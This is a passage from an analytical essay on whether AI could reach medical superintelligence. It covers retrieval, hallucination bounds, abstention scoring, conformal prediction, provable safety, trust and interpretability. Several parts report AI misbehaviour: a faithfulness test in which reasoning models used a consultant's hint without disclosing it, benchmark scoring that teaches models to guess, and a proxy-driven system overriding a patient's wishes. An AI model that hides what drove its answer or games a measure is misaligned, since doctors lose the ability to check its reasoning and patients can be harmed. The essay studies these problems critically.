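Many medical systems use retrieval, in which software searches a trusted collection, such as medical journals or a hospital's guidelines, and adds the passages it finds to the question. The LLM then writes its answer from those passages, so the answer can reflect a guideline published last week, and a doctor can follow the references. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, including Almanac, which answers clinical questions from authoritative medical sources. The paper also suggests using test results to decide what to search. For example, if a system invents facts mostly about rare diseases, its developers can connect it to a rare-disease database for those questions.

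Retrieval makes invented facts less common, but it can fail at every step. The search may miss the right passage, or find one about a different kind of patient. Even with the right passage, an LLM may add something the passage doesn't support. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) points out that this last error is avoidable in principle, because software could compare the answer with the source and reject whatever the source doesn't support. Even with that check, the source itself could be wrong or out of date.

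Retrieval has had mixed results in medical tests. The clinical tools that search the literature beat general models on NOHARM but did worse than them on the New York clinicians' questions, where the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they invented facts. Retrieval also helps least with diagnosis, which is the hardest part of the job. A system can look up how to treat a clot in the lung, but it has to judge from the case itself whether a particular breathless woman has one.

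### Exact tools

Software can calculate some medical answers exactly, such as unit conversions, infusion rates and weight-based doses. Mullie argues that having an LLM generate these answers adds unnecessary uncertainty. He wants a "generative" component to interpret the case, weigh incomplete evidence and decide what needs calculating, and a "normative" component to run validated calculations, retrieve approved facts and enforce limits.

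Ordinary software can meet this standard, and engineers can check that it does by conventional means. But the guarantee covers only whether the software calculates the output correctly from its inputs. Suppose a drug's dose is 1 mg per kilogram, and a patient's weight is recorded as 176 kg because somebody entered it in pounds. The software will return 176 mg when the patient needs 80 mg. A limit on plausible weights wouldn't catch this, because some patients do weigh 176 kg.

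Adding up a clinical score correctly doesn't improve any judgements that go into it. Doctors often use the Wells score, for example, to estimate how likely a clot in the lung is. It adds up points for seven findings, and a total above 4 means that a clot is likely. A fast heart rate is worth 1.5 points, but 3 points depend on whether the doctor judges a clot to be more likely than any other diagnosis. If a patient's only other finding is a fast heart rate, that judgement determines whether the total is 1.5 ("unlikely") or 4.5 ("likely").

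### Is a reliable knowledge graph what we need?

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between concepts. One link might record that diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, and another that kidney disease causes anaemia. Together they form a chain of reasoning from diabetes to anaemia. Dedhia and colleagues at Princeton claim in their paper's subtitle that a reliable graph "is what we need" for superintelligence in a specialised domain.

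The team used a large medical graph to write training material for their model, which doesn't consult the graph when it answers a question. Software picked chains of up to three links from the graph, and an LLM turned each chain into a multiple-choice question about a patient. A stronger LLM wrote out the reasoning, and two LLMs threw out items that didn't follow from the chain. The team then trained an openly available model, QwQ-32B, on these questions.

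The trained model beat OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test favoured it. The team made the 3,675 test questions from the same graph and with the same software as the training questions. They removed training questions that used exactly the same chain as a test question but kept those that shared part of one, to see whether the model could recombine facts it had learned. They also chose their own model's answers by a vote over as many as 16 attempts at each question, while o3 and Gemini got one attempt.

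Results on tests from elsewhere were much less impressive. With voting allowed both with and without the training, training on the graph lowered QwQ's score on American licensing questions from 87.1% to 85.4%. It raised the scores on three other medical tests by 0.2 to 1.6 points.

One of the paper's own examples shows how easily an LLM can depart from the graph. The chain links a rare lung disease to high pressure in the lung's arteries, and then to treatment with nitric oxide. But nitric oxide isn't among the four options, and the answer given is sildenafil, a drug the chain doesn't mention. Sildenafil may be a reasonable answer, but it came from an LLM's general knowledge, not from the graph.

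A system could use a graph more strictly by checking every claim in an answer against it before anyone sees the answer. This would catch a claim that a drug treats a disease when it doesn't. But the graph's links are general, and many are vague. A "may treat" link between a drug and clots doesn't help decide whether to give the drug to a woman who had a bleeding ulcer last month. Dedhia and colleagues also found that chains of more than three links often made little sense, and acknowledge that the graph covers only a fixed set of concepts.

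### Models that check each other

The simplest way to combine models is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. This reduces errors that come from chance. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a majority of five independent attempts will be right 84% of the time. But if it is right only 30% of the time, because it has learned something false, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model's most persistent mistakes look more certain. Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but on hard cases they often make the same ones.

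One model can also criticise another's answer and ask for changes. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 prompts designed to draw out unsafe medical answers. DeepSeek R1 or Google's Med-PaLM wrote each answer. Two other LLMs assessed it, one against the American Medical Association's ethical principles and the other on a five-level scale of risk. If the answer failed, the first model received a list of the problems and tried again, for up to five rounds. With DeepSeek R1, the loop cut the ethics violation score by 89% and brought 92% of the risky answers down to an acceptable level. About 6% of the prompts given to DeepSeek R1, and 8% of those given to Med-PaLM, never produced an answer that passed.

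These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The LLMs that prompted the changes also graded the results, so an answer could score better by fitting their biases without becoming safer. The scale also counts most of medicine as a risk, because an answer that suggested a diagnosis or treatment could not pass if following it might do harm. The revision instructions emphasised avoiding claims about diagnosis or treatment. The loop may therefore have made answers safer mainly by making them less medical, which is sensible for a public chatbot but no use for a system meant to replace a doctor. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, showing that all 900 of DeepSeek's prompts passed within five rounds and that 52 failed.

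### Must language models make things up?

An LLM hallucinates when it states something plausible but false. Kalai and Vempala proved that some LLMs must hallucinate even if all their training text is true.

Suppose an LLM's training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Since a fifth of the mentions are one-offs, about a fifth of future mentions will probably be of people whose birthdays haven't come up yet. (Alan Turing worked out this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.) An LLM that imitates the text well will therefore give birthdays it hasn't seen in about a fifth of its statements about birthdays. It can't know these dates, and only one day in 365 is right, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

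In the theorem, each training document contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. With at least 99% probability over possible sets of training text,

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, n. F is the number of true statements of that kind, and H is the number of plausible false ones. C measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if it produces each kind of statement about as often as real text does, whether or not its stated confidence is accurate. With a million documents, M at 20%, perfect calibration and vastly more false statements than true ones, the model must hallucinate at least 19.3% of the time.

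The theorem's assumptions exclude most of what a doctor needs to know. It covers arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as a dose that appears in a single case report, and it assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. It gives no reason to expect errors about facts that appear many times in the training text, such as the usual treatment for a clot, or about things that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of their bound no longer implies any minimum hallucination rate once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements, though the paper also derives new lower bounds.

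Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They imagine giving a model a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and using the probability it assigns to each one to sort them. If it sorts a share m of them wrongly, then when it writes its own statements,

error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

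V/E is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones for a question, and is usually tiny. δ again measures miscalibration. If the model sorts 10% of statements wrongly and the other two terms are close to zero, at least 20% of what it writes will be wrong.

A system that may abstain can escape this bound by having a large δ. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates. It also fails to imitate its training text, because people write "I don't know" much less often, so its δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. This failure doesn't matter to a hospital, which has no need for a system that imitates text. Developers already give up some of this imitation when they train models further to be helpful and accurate. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice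 questions before this further training and noticeably less so after it.

However, abstaining doesn't supply the missing fact. If a fifth of the questions depend on facts the system can't work out on its own, it can avoid errors on those questions only by declining to answer or looking up the facts. The theorem then limits the system's usefulness without outside help, rather than its truthfulness.

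Some errors come from the patients' data rather than the model. *AI's Errors May Be Impossible to Eliminate*, an essay by complex systems researcher Carlos Gershenson reprinted in Naked Capitalism, describes his attempt to predict which university students in Mexico would graduate on time. Even with data on more than half a million students, the best algorithms were right only about 80% of the time, because students with identical records often had different outcomes. Similarly, if 10% of patients with a particular record have a clot, any system that answers yes or no from that record will be wrong for at least 10% of them.

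Gershenson suggests that human supervision may therefore always be necessary. But a doctor who reads the same record has the same problem. Solving it takes more information, such as a scan, which a system can also order. So his argument rules out a perfect system, but not one that is better than every doctor.

### Saying "I don't know"

LLMs could avoid inventing facts by abstaining, but they rarely do. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests teach it to guess. Adding a search tool doesn't change this, because guessing can still raise the score when the search finds nothing.

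They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model is right with probability c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would expect to lose a point by answering, so it does better to abstain.

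This is a sensible reform, but a single threshold doesn't suit medicine. A doctor can be 90% sure that a sore throat will clear up by itself and leave it at that, but needs to be surer than that to rule out a clot in a breathless woman. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. They consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on how the model is used. A hospital knows how it will use the model, so it could set different thresholds for different decisions.

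Current evidence about abstention comes mostly from small tests of older models. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about things that don't exist. They invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a made-up concept meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So models often answered as if a concept were real when a more direct question would have led them to doubt it. Overall error rates differed a lot, from 73.3% for Gemma 3 to 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the models that abstained more on made-up concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

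*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) got better results by combining an instruction to abstain with a separate gate on the model's output. Across three models, this system answered when it should have abstained on 0% to 4% of 50 test items. Even zero errors on 50 items would show only that the true error rate was probably below 6%. In another test, the researchers withheld the evidence for 100 questions, so abstaining was always correct. GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 without help and none after a simple instruction to abstain. But a program that always abstained would also have got a perfect score, so this test doesn't show that the model could tell which questions to answer.

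For diagnosis, the system needs to detect when it is too confident about a particular case. Wang and colleagues cite a method that accounts for how unusual a case is and that reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 60%. Even with a small average gap, the system could still make a few confident, fatal mistakes.

Abstaining is riskier in medicine than in a quiz because doing nothing can be dangerous, as it often was in the NOHARM cases. An "I don't know" is safe only if it leads to something useful, such as another test or a specialist who can see the patient soon. Otherwise, the patient may be better off with a good guess.

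### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. It works with any model, even one whose own confidence estimates are inaccurate.

The developer starts with n patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the model didn't learn from. For each one, the developer calculates a score,

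s = 1 − (the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis),

so a high score means that the truth surprised the model. The developer chooses a tolerable miss rate, α, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off, q, is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the system lists

every diagnosis y for which 1 − p(y) ≤ q,

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to y. Then

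P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose there are 999 earlier patients and α is 10%, so q is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the list includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 7%. For the breathless woman, the model might give pneumonia 60%, a clot 20%, a heart problem 12% and a panic attack 5%, so the list would contain the first three.

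The proof relies on the new patient being like the earlier ones, in the sense that her score is equally likely to fall at any position among theirs. Her score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. If a hospital calibrates the method on its own emergency patients and a family practice then uses it, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also covers only what was counted as the correct answer in the earlier cases. If an expert panel supplied those answers, the list will contain the panel's verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the panel is right.

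A bigger problem is that 90% is an average over all patients. Coverage, the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis, could be 95% for nine-tenths of patients and 45% for the rest.

| | Patients | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patients | 9,000 | 8,550 (95%) | 450 |
| A badly served tenth | 1,000 | 450 (45%) | 550 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 |

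The guarantee of 90% coverage holds on average across all patients, but for one group, a tenth of the total, the list is wrong more than half the time. That group accounts for more than half of all misses. It might be pregnant women, or people with several illnesses at once. If the developer knows which patients belong to the group, a separate cut-off for them restores 90% coverage, though usually with longer lists. This requires enough earlier cases from each group, and the new guarantee is still only an average within the group. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual patient and still give usefully short lists.

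The method also requires large tests to show that serious errors are rare. For a miss rate of one in 10,000, the cut-off formula needs at least 9,999 earlier patients. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the sorted scores, and the only safe list is one that contains every disease. With exactly 9,999, the cut-off is the highest score, so one bizarre case could make everybody's list very long. Even then, the rate of one in 10,000 is an average over different samples of earlier patients. To be 95% sure of it for the sample actually used, the developer needs about 30,000 patients, as under the rule of three.

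Conformal prediction is still useful for deciding when to abstain. A system could act alone only when its list contains a single diagnosis, and otherwise order a test or call a doctor. But the 90% guarantee doesn't carry over to patients with one-item lists, so someone would have to measure the error rate among them separately. A list of diagnoses also isn't enough to decide what to do about them.

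### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to prove that it is safe instead of relying mainly on tests. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and engineers brought this below 0.4% once they had better theory. Their approach has three parts:

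- a world model, which describes mathematically what the system's actions will do
- a specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For an infusion pump, the world model would cover the pump's motor and the strength of the drug. The specification would set a maximum amount that the pump may deliver per hour. The verifier would prove that no sequence of inputs makes the software exceed that maximum, which testing can't show because testers can't try every sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers already verify properties of medical device software.

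Medical diagnosis is also among their examples. The world model is "a model of the human body" plus environmental factors, and the specification is that the system should diagnose diseases precisely and offer "precise and effective treatment recommendations". Nobody can write a proof about a specification worded like that, so the idea is still far from a working doctor. By contrast, in their example of translating a computer program into another language, the specification is that the new program must do the same as the old one, which mathematics can express.

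It is hard to specify "good for this patient". Whether a blood thinner is good for the breathless woman depends partly on how she feels about the risk of bleeding, and she may change her mind. A developer could replace "good" with something measurable, such as being alive after 90 days. But Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure which usually tracks what people want can stop doing so when a capable system aims at it. A system that aimed only at 90-day survival might keep a dying man on a ventilator for three months against his wishes. A rule about consent would help in that case, but the developer would have to define consent for patients who are confused or unconscious.

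The world model is just as hard, because it has to predict what each treatment would do to this particular patient, including the treatments that nobody gives her. That is the question the AI Clinician couldn't settle from hospital records. A small inaccuracy also builds up over time. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

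(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With a 1% chance of error in each four-hour block, the guaranteed chance of avoiding any error is only 83% over the 18 blocks in three days of intensive care, and less than 1% over 90 days.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes those assumptions explicit. They also expect AI to help write and criticise specifications. I think they are right that explicit assumptions are better than hidden ones. But if the model of the body represents its uncertainty accurately, the proof will often show only that the treatment has, for example, a 10% chance of doing serious harm, which a doctor could have guessed without the proof.

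More recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for systems that verify a world model while learning it. It presents this as a vision, supported by early results on parts of the problem, such as measuring how far a simplified model departs from the original. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews the wider field and warns that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to use. An error in what the system observes or remembers can lead to an unsafe decision, then persist through later updates.

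For now, proof is most useful for the limited parts of a clinical system that have clear rules. A developer could prove that the software never orders a drug listed among the patient's allergies, or never acts without a doctor when the patient is under 18. Such limits would prevent some serious errors, but they would not stop the system from missing a clot.

### Are language models enough?

Mullie concludes that LLMs alone won't produce medical superintelligence. He argues that they don't reliably learn from experience or follow exact instructions, and that they can solve a problem once and then fail on an almost identical one. He is especially worried about systems that improve themselves. When an ordinary LLM invents a fact, the mistake may disappear when the conversation ends. A self-improving system might turn the same mistake into a rule, a stored memory or a test for later versions,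 and each of them would inherit it.

False lessons can accumulate even when reviewers catch most of them. Suppose a system draws 1,000 lessons a month from its cases, 1% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones. One false lesson a month still gets through, so after two years the system has 24. Each affects every later patient it applies to, and some may have shaped later lessons.

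Mullie's remedies are to keep some facts and calculations fixed and to have doctors oversee the system. Fixing the calculations is clearly a good idea. Fixing facts is riskier, because medicine sometimes discovers that an accepted fact is wrong, although he allows the boundary between what is fixed and what is learned to move as evidence changes. Doctors are also an awkward choice to judge a system that is supposed to surpass them, because they might remove something true it had learned if they believed it was an error. Trial results would be a better test where they exist.

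His company, Doximity, would benefit if readers agreed with him. It sells to the medical profession and runs its own AI assistant, Doximity Ask, and the essay promotes a programme in which more than 12,000 American healthcare providers help improve the assistant. If medical superintelligence depended on doctors' oversight, a company would need a network of doctors like this. The essay also offers no experiments. These are reasons to look for independent evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

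The case against him is that better models keep making extra machinery unnecessary. On Microsoft's diagnostic cases, switching to a newer model raised the score far more than simulating a panel of doctors did. Some weaknesses that looked fundamental have also gone away. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Their theory also doesn't imply that models must always fail at rule-based tasks, so future LLMs may make arithmetic errors extremely rarely.

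I think each side is right about a different kind of error. Calculators are already nearly perfect at arithmetic, and most developers can connect one to an LLM today, so there is little point in waiting for LLMs to become as accurate. But exact tools would prevent only a small part of the harm, because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a calculator can't detect when a model should have used it. Better models might greatly reduce those errors, but only new tests can show by how much.

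Developers could settle part of the dispute by experiment. They could run the same LLM with and without Mullie's fixed components on thousands of cases, let both versions learn from their mistakes for a year, and retest them every month on new cases. If Mullie is right, the version without fixed components should start failing at tasks it used to do correctly.

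## Must we understand the system's reasons and aims?

No existing technique guarantees that a treatment is right for a particular patient, so doctors would like to see how a system reached its recommendation and judge the reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether doctors need to do this. Medicine has long used drugs that work for unknown reasons, and a system with a good enough record might deserve the same acceptance. But that record comes from tests, which are good evidence only if the system behaves the same way with real patients. Whether it does depends partly on its aims, so these matter even to a doctor who doesn't care about its reasons. An aim here means a result that training has made the system's behaviour tend towards, such as a high rating from users, and doesn't imply that the system wants anything.

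### Is tested accuracy enough?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that evidence that a medical AI works is often enough to justify using it, even if nobody can explain how it works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, set out his case before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Trials can show that such drugs help without showing why, and London thinks AI should be held to the same standard. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because choosing a less accurate system that is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

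Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Patients got a clear explanation for the operation, but trials later showed that the theory was wrong and the operation needlessly drastic.

Suppose an opaque system misses the clot in 10 of every 1,000 patients who have one, while a system that doctors can understand misses 30. The second system is the better choice only if its explanations help doctors catch more than 20 of those 30 misses. That would be hard to achieve, since explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of people working with AI.

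Hatherley and his co-authors reply that accuracy doesn't guarantee any benefit to patients, because doctors may ignore a system they can't understand. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas on a slide, and said it didn't need to be very accurate because they would examine those areas themselves. The risk that doctors will ignore a system is a good reason to prefer an understandable adviser, but a much weaker reason to require understanding of an autonomous system, which has no doctor to persuade. They also cite a citizens' jury whose members were less likely to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

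Sometimes we don't have to choose between an accurate model and one we can understand. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite recent work in which understandable models were as accurate as the best opaque ones. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a philosophical comparison of approaches to opaque medical AI, also favours building models to be understandable from the start. This is practical for a program that predicts risk from a few dozen measurements. But nobody has built a model with an LLM's abilities whose whole computation a doctor could follow, so we still face that choice with clinical superintelligence.

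Aspirin is also an imperfect comparison. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm can also become wrong without changing. In the paper's hypothetical example, an algorithm learns to diagnose more serious cancers in people from a postcode with a toxic factory. The factory closes, but the algorithm keeps giving the same diagnoses, and some patients have surgery they don't need. Overtreatment is hard to spot because a patient whose harmless tumour was removed looks like a successful case.

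Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the problem. But if doctors could see how much weight the algorithm gave to the postcode, anyone who knew the factory had closed could have raised the alarm the same day. Probably the best argument for understanding a system with a good record is that knowing its reasons helps people notice when the conditions behind that record no longer hold.

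### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's results if they come from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its steps. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. They take four kinds of evidence of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

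- verification and validation, which compare a system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or an accident of how somebody built the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

They also argue that transparency can't replace this evidence. Suppose a developer adds a second program to explain the first, perhaps by highlighting the part of a mole that led to a diagnosis of skin cancer. A doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first correctly. If the second program is also opaque, the doctor has the same problem with it as with the first.

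That argument is sound against untested explanations. But testers can check an explanation by changing the part of the image it highlights and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. They don't need to understand every step of the program that produced the explanation, just as Durán and Jongsma don't need to understand every step of the diagnostic program.

Their definition of reliability is also too weak to settle whether a hospital should use a system. A process counts as reliable if its next results are more likely to be trustworthy than they would be if its earlier results had been right by luck. A system that gave the right dose 90% of the time would easily meet this condition, but no hospital should use it.

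The four kinds of evidence would also be harder to collect for a system that surpassed doctors, because there would be fewer known solutions to compare it with and experts might reject its best answers. Durán and Jongsma were writing about systems that advise doctors, and they say human expertise has no equal in automated decision-making. Without the experts, their case depends mostly on outcomes and the system's history.

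Another objection is that a system's reliability doesn't give a doctor knowledge about a particular patient. *The epistemic cost of opacity* considers a doctor who relies on an accurate but opaque system to estimate the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. The paper argues that even if his belief about her risk is true, it isn't knowledge, because from his point of view it could easily have been false. If the system is right for 99 patients in 100, he can't tell whether she is the exception.

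The usual reply is that human judgement is opaque too. Doctors act on a colleague's opinion without being able to inspect the colleague's brain, and people often misremember or invent reasons for what they decided. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a similar point about AI in science. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks somebody should be able to explain the criteria behind each classification on request, and Peters replies that this overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are.

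The comparison is fair, but a doctor can still ask a colleague whether she noticed that the patient was pregnant, and they can look at the notes together. The colleague may be wrong about why she first thought of a clot, but the doctor can check the facts she relied on. With an AI system, too, an accurate account of how it reached its answer would be useful, but it matters more that the doctor can check the facts the answer depends on.

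Durán and Jongsma agree that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. They describe an algorithm that reliably predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first. More accurate predictions would reduce unnecessary treatment, but someone would still have to decide how much risk from antibiotics is worth taking.

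### Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers think that no amount of accuracy could make an AI system trustworthy. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) distinguishes trust from reliance by comparing a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do it again, without trusting her. The patient has a painful chronic illness and both relies on and trusts the family doctor who has treated him for 15 years to help him.

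Hatherley considers several accounts of what trust requires. On some, trust requires believing that the other person has goodwill towards us or takes our interests into account because they are ours. On another, we trust people when we think they ought to do something, and we can blame them if they don't. In his view, AI systems have no motives and can't be responsible, so they can't be trusted on any of these accounts. He worries that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will lose a relationship that is valuable in itself.

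His premises are plausible for current systems, but his conclusion is mostly about the meaning of the word "trust". He accepts that AI can be reliable and that people can rely on it. Justified trust rests on evidence, and it doesn't require the system to have goodwill or be open to blame. An unconscious patient in an ambulance needs the right treatment more than a trusting relationship.

Goodwill still matters in practice, because a doctor who cares about a patient will usually try to help in situations that no rule or test anticipated. If a system has no goodwill, somebody else has to anticipate those situations or take responsibility for them. In the opinion paper *Not someone, but something*, Beger (2025) therefore thinks that trust should rest on the developers, hospitals and regulators around the system, and that somebody must always be responsible for its decisions. But, as with a supervising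 doctor, having someone to hold responsible doesn't make the system safer.

Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a more testable arrangement. He separates intrinsic trust, which comes from understanding a system's output, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence that the system works. Explanations may persuade doctors to try a system, but he thinks evidence that it works should decide whether a hospital uses it. The developer would make three promises: that the system is well calibrated, that it works for every group of patients it is meant for, and that it signals uncertainty when a case is unlike those it learned from. Each promise would come with agreed measurements and an agreed response if it is broken. For example, the hospital might suspend the system if its calibration became significantly worse than it was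 at installation.

This avoids the argument about whether machines can be trustworthy. But Kelly acknowledges that many of the measurements have no accepted threshold, and that the framework suits classification models better than LLMs. None of the three promises covers the system's aims.

### Explanations added afterwards

Many attempts to explain opaque systems use a separate method to produce post-hoc explanations from the system's inputs and outputs. Hatherley and colleagues describe three kinds. A saliency mask highlights the words or parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Prototype selection shows a similar earlier case. Sensitivity analysis measures how uncertainty about the inputs affects the output. All three leave the original system unchanged, so they don't reduce its accuracy.

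The explanation is weak because it only approximates the system. Suppose a developer explains an opaque system with a short list of rules that gives the same answer as the system for 950 of 1,000 patients. If the system is wrong for 20 patients, all 20 could be among the 50 for whom the rules give a different answer. The rules would then explain none of the system's errors, even though they matched most of its correct answers.

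Even an accurate explanation may contain too little information to be useful. A mask that highlights a shadow on a breast scan shows a radiologist where the software found something, but not why the shadow suggests cancer rather than a cyst. If the radiologist had already seen the shadow and thought it harmless, the highlight gives no reason to reconsider. Hatherley and his co-authors distinguish an explanation of how a system reached its answer from a justification, which gives reasons to think the answer is good. A doctor deciding whether to operate needs a justification, and most of these explanation methods don't provide one.

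A false explanation can be worse than none. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that plausible explanations that don't reflect what the system did can create misplaced confidence. Beger cites a study in which people trusted an AI system more after it made a mistake, provided it gave a plausible reason. If a false reason raises trust as much as a true one, it could hide a persistent fault.

### Reasoning that doctors can read

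LLMs can also write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer builds on these steps, so they can affect it in a way a separate explanation can't. But the steps don't record all of the model's computation, and a model can write a sensible argument for an answer it would have given anyway.

Researchers can test whether the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they match what drove the answer. They ask the model the same question twice, adding a hint the second time. In a medical version, the hint might be that a senior consultant suspects pneumonia. If the answer changes from a clot to pneumonia, but the written reasoning includes only the cough and the X-ray, it has left out something that influenced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran tests of this kind on general questions and found that reasoning models often used the hint without mentioning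 it.

This is a serious problem for a supervising doctor. Unless the model mentions the consultant, the doctor sees what looks like a second, independent opinion in favour of pneumonia and may not know to discount it.

Some systems also show when they search the literature, use a calculator or examine part of an image. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes doctors trust the systems more. The researchers gave 315 cases with images, mostly from medical exams and textbooks, to OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and GPT-4o. Three American doctors compared the answers and written reasoning without knowing which model had produced them.

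In one case, a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma had a heart rate of 194. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it also considered adenosine first, but then searched for whether the drug is safe in asthma, found a guideline warning against it and correctly chose verapamil. A doctor could check that guideline within a minute.

The doctors preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. The next most common reasons were that it used specific parts of the image and that it corrected its own mistakes. When they didn't prefer it, the most common reasons were that it repeated itself without making progress or misapplied relevant evidence it had found.

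The doctors also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ranked first | 154 (49%) | 101 (32%) |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (24% of its wrong answers) | 67 (27% of its wrong answers) |
| Correct answers not ranked first | 5 (5% of its correct answers) | 37 (53% of its correct answers) |

The version with tools was right in only 34.9% of cases, and nearly a third of its answers that doctors ranked first were wrong. Yan and colleagues treat those 49 cases as over-reliance. That may be too harsh, since the doctors had to rank one answer first in every case, even if all three were wrong. A doctor who ranked an answer first might have been willing to act on it, or might only have thought it the least bad. The study also didn't measure what doctors would do for a real patient.

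It also didn't test whether the reasoning was faithful. The doctors judged whether it was coherent, used the evidence in the case and resembled their own thinking, and invented reasoning can meet all three criteria. The record of tool use is more reliable, because software either ran a search or didn't. But as Yan and colleagues point out, it doesn't show why the model chose that search, or why it searched at all. A model could look up three guidelines, find that two conflict with its first idea and cite only the third.

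So readable reasoning is most useful when it leads a doctor to something outside the system, such as the guideline on adenosine. It is much less useful as evidence of how the system works. It may also become harder to get. Yan and colleagues chose o3, already an old model, because users could not see the reasoning steps of newer ones.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model without relying on what it writes about itself. They record the activity inside the network as it answers and look for patterns that go with a particular concept, such as a disease. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the answer changes. This second step is essential because a pattern may accompany a diagnosis without affecting it.

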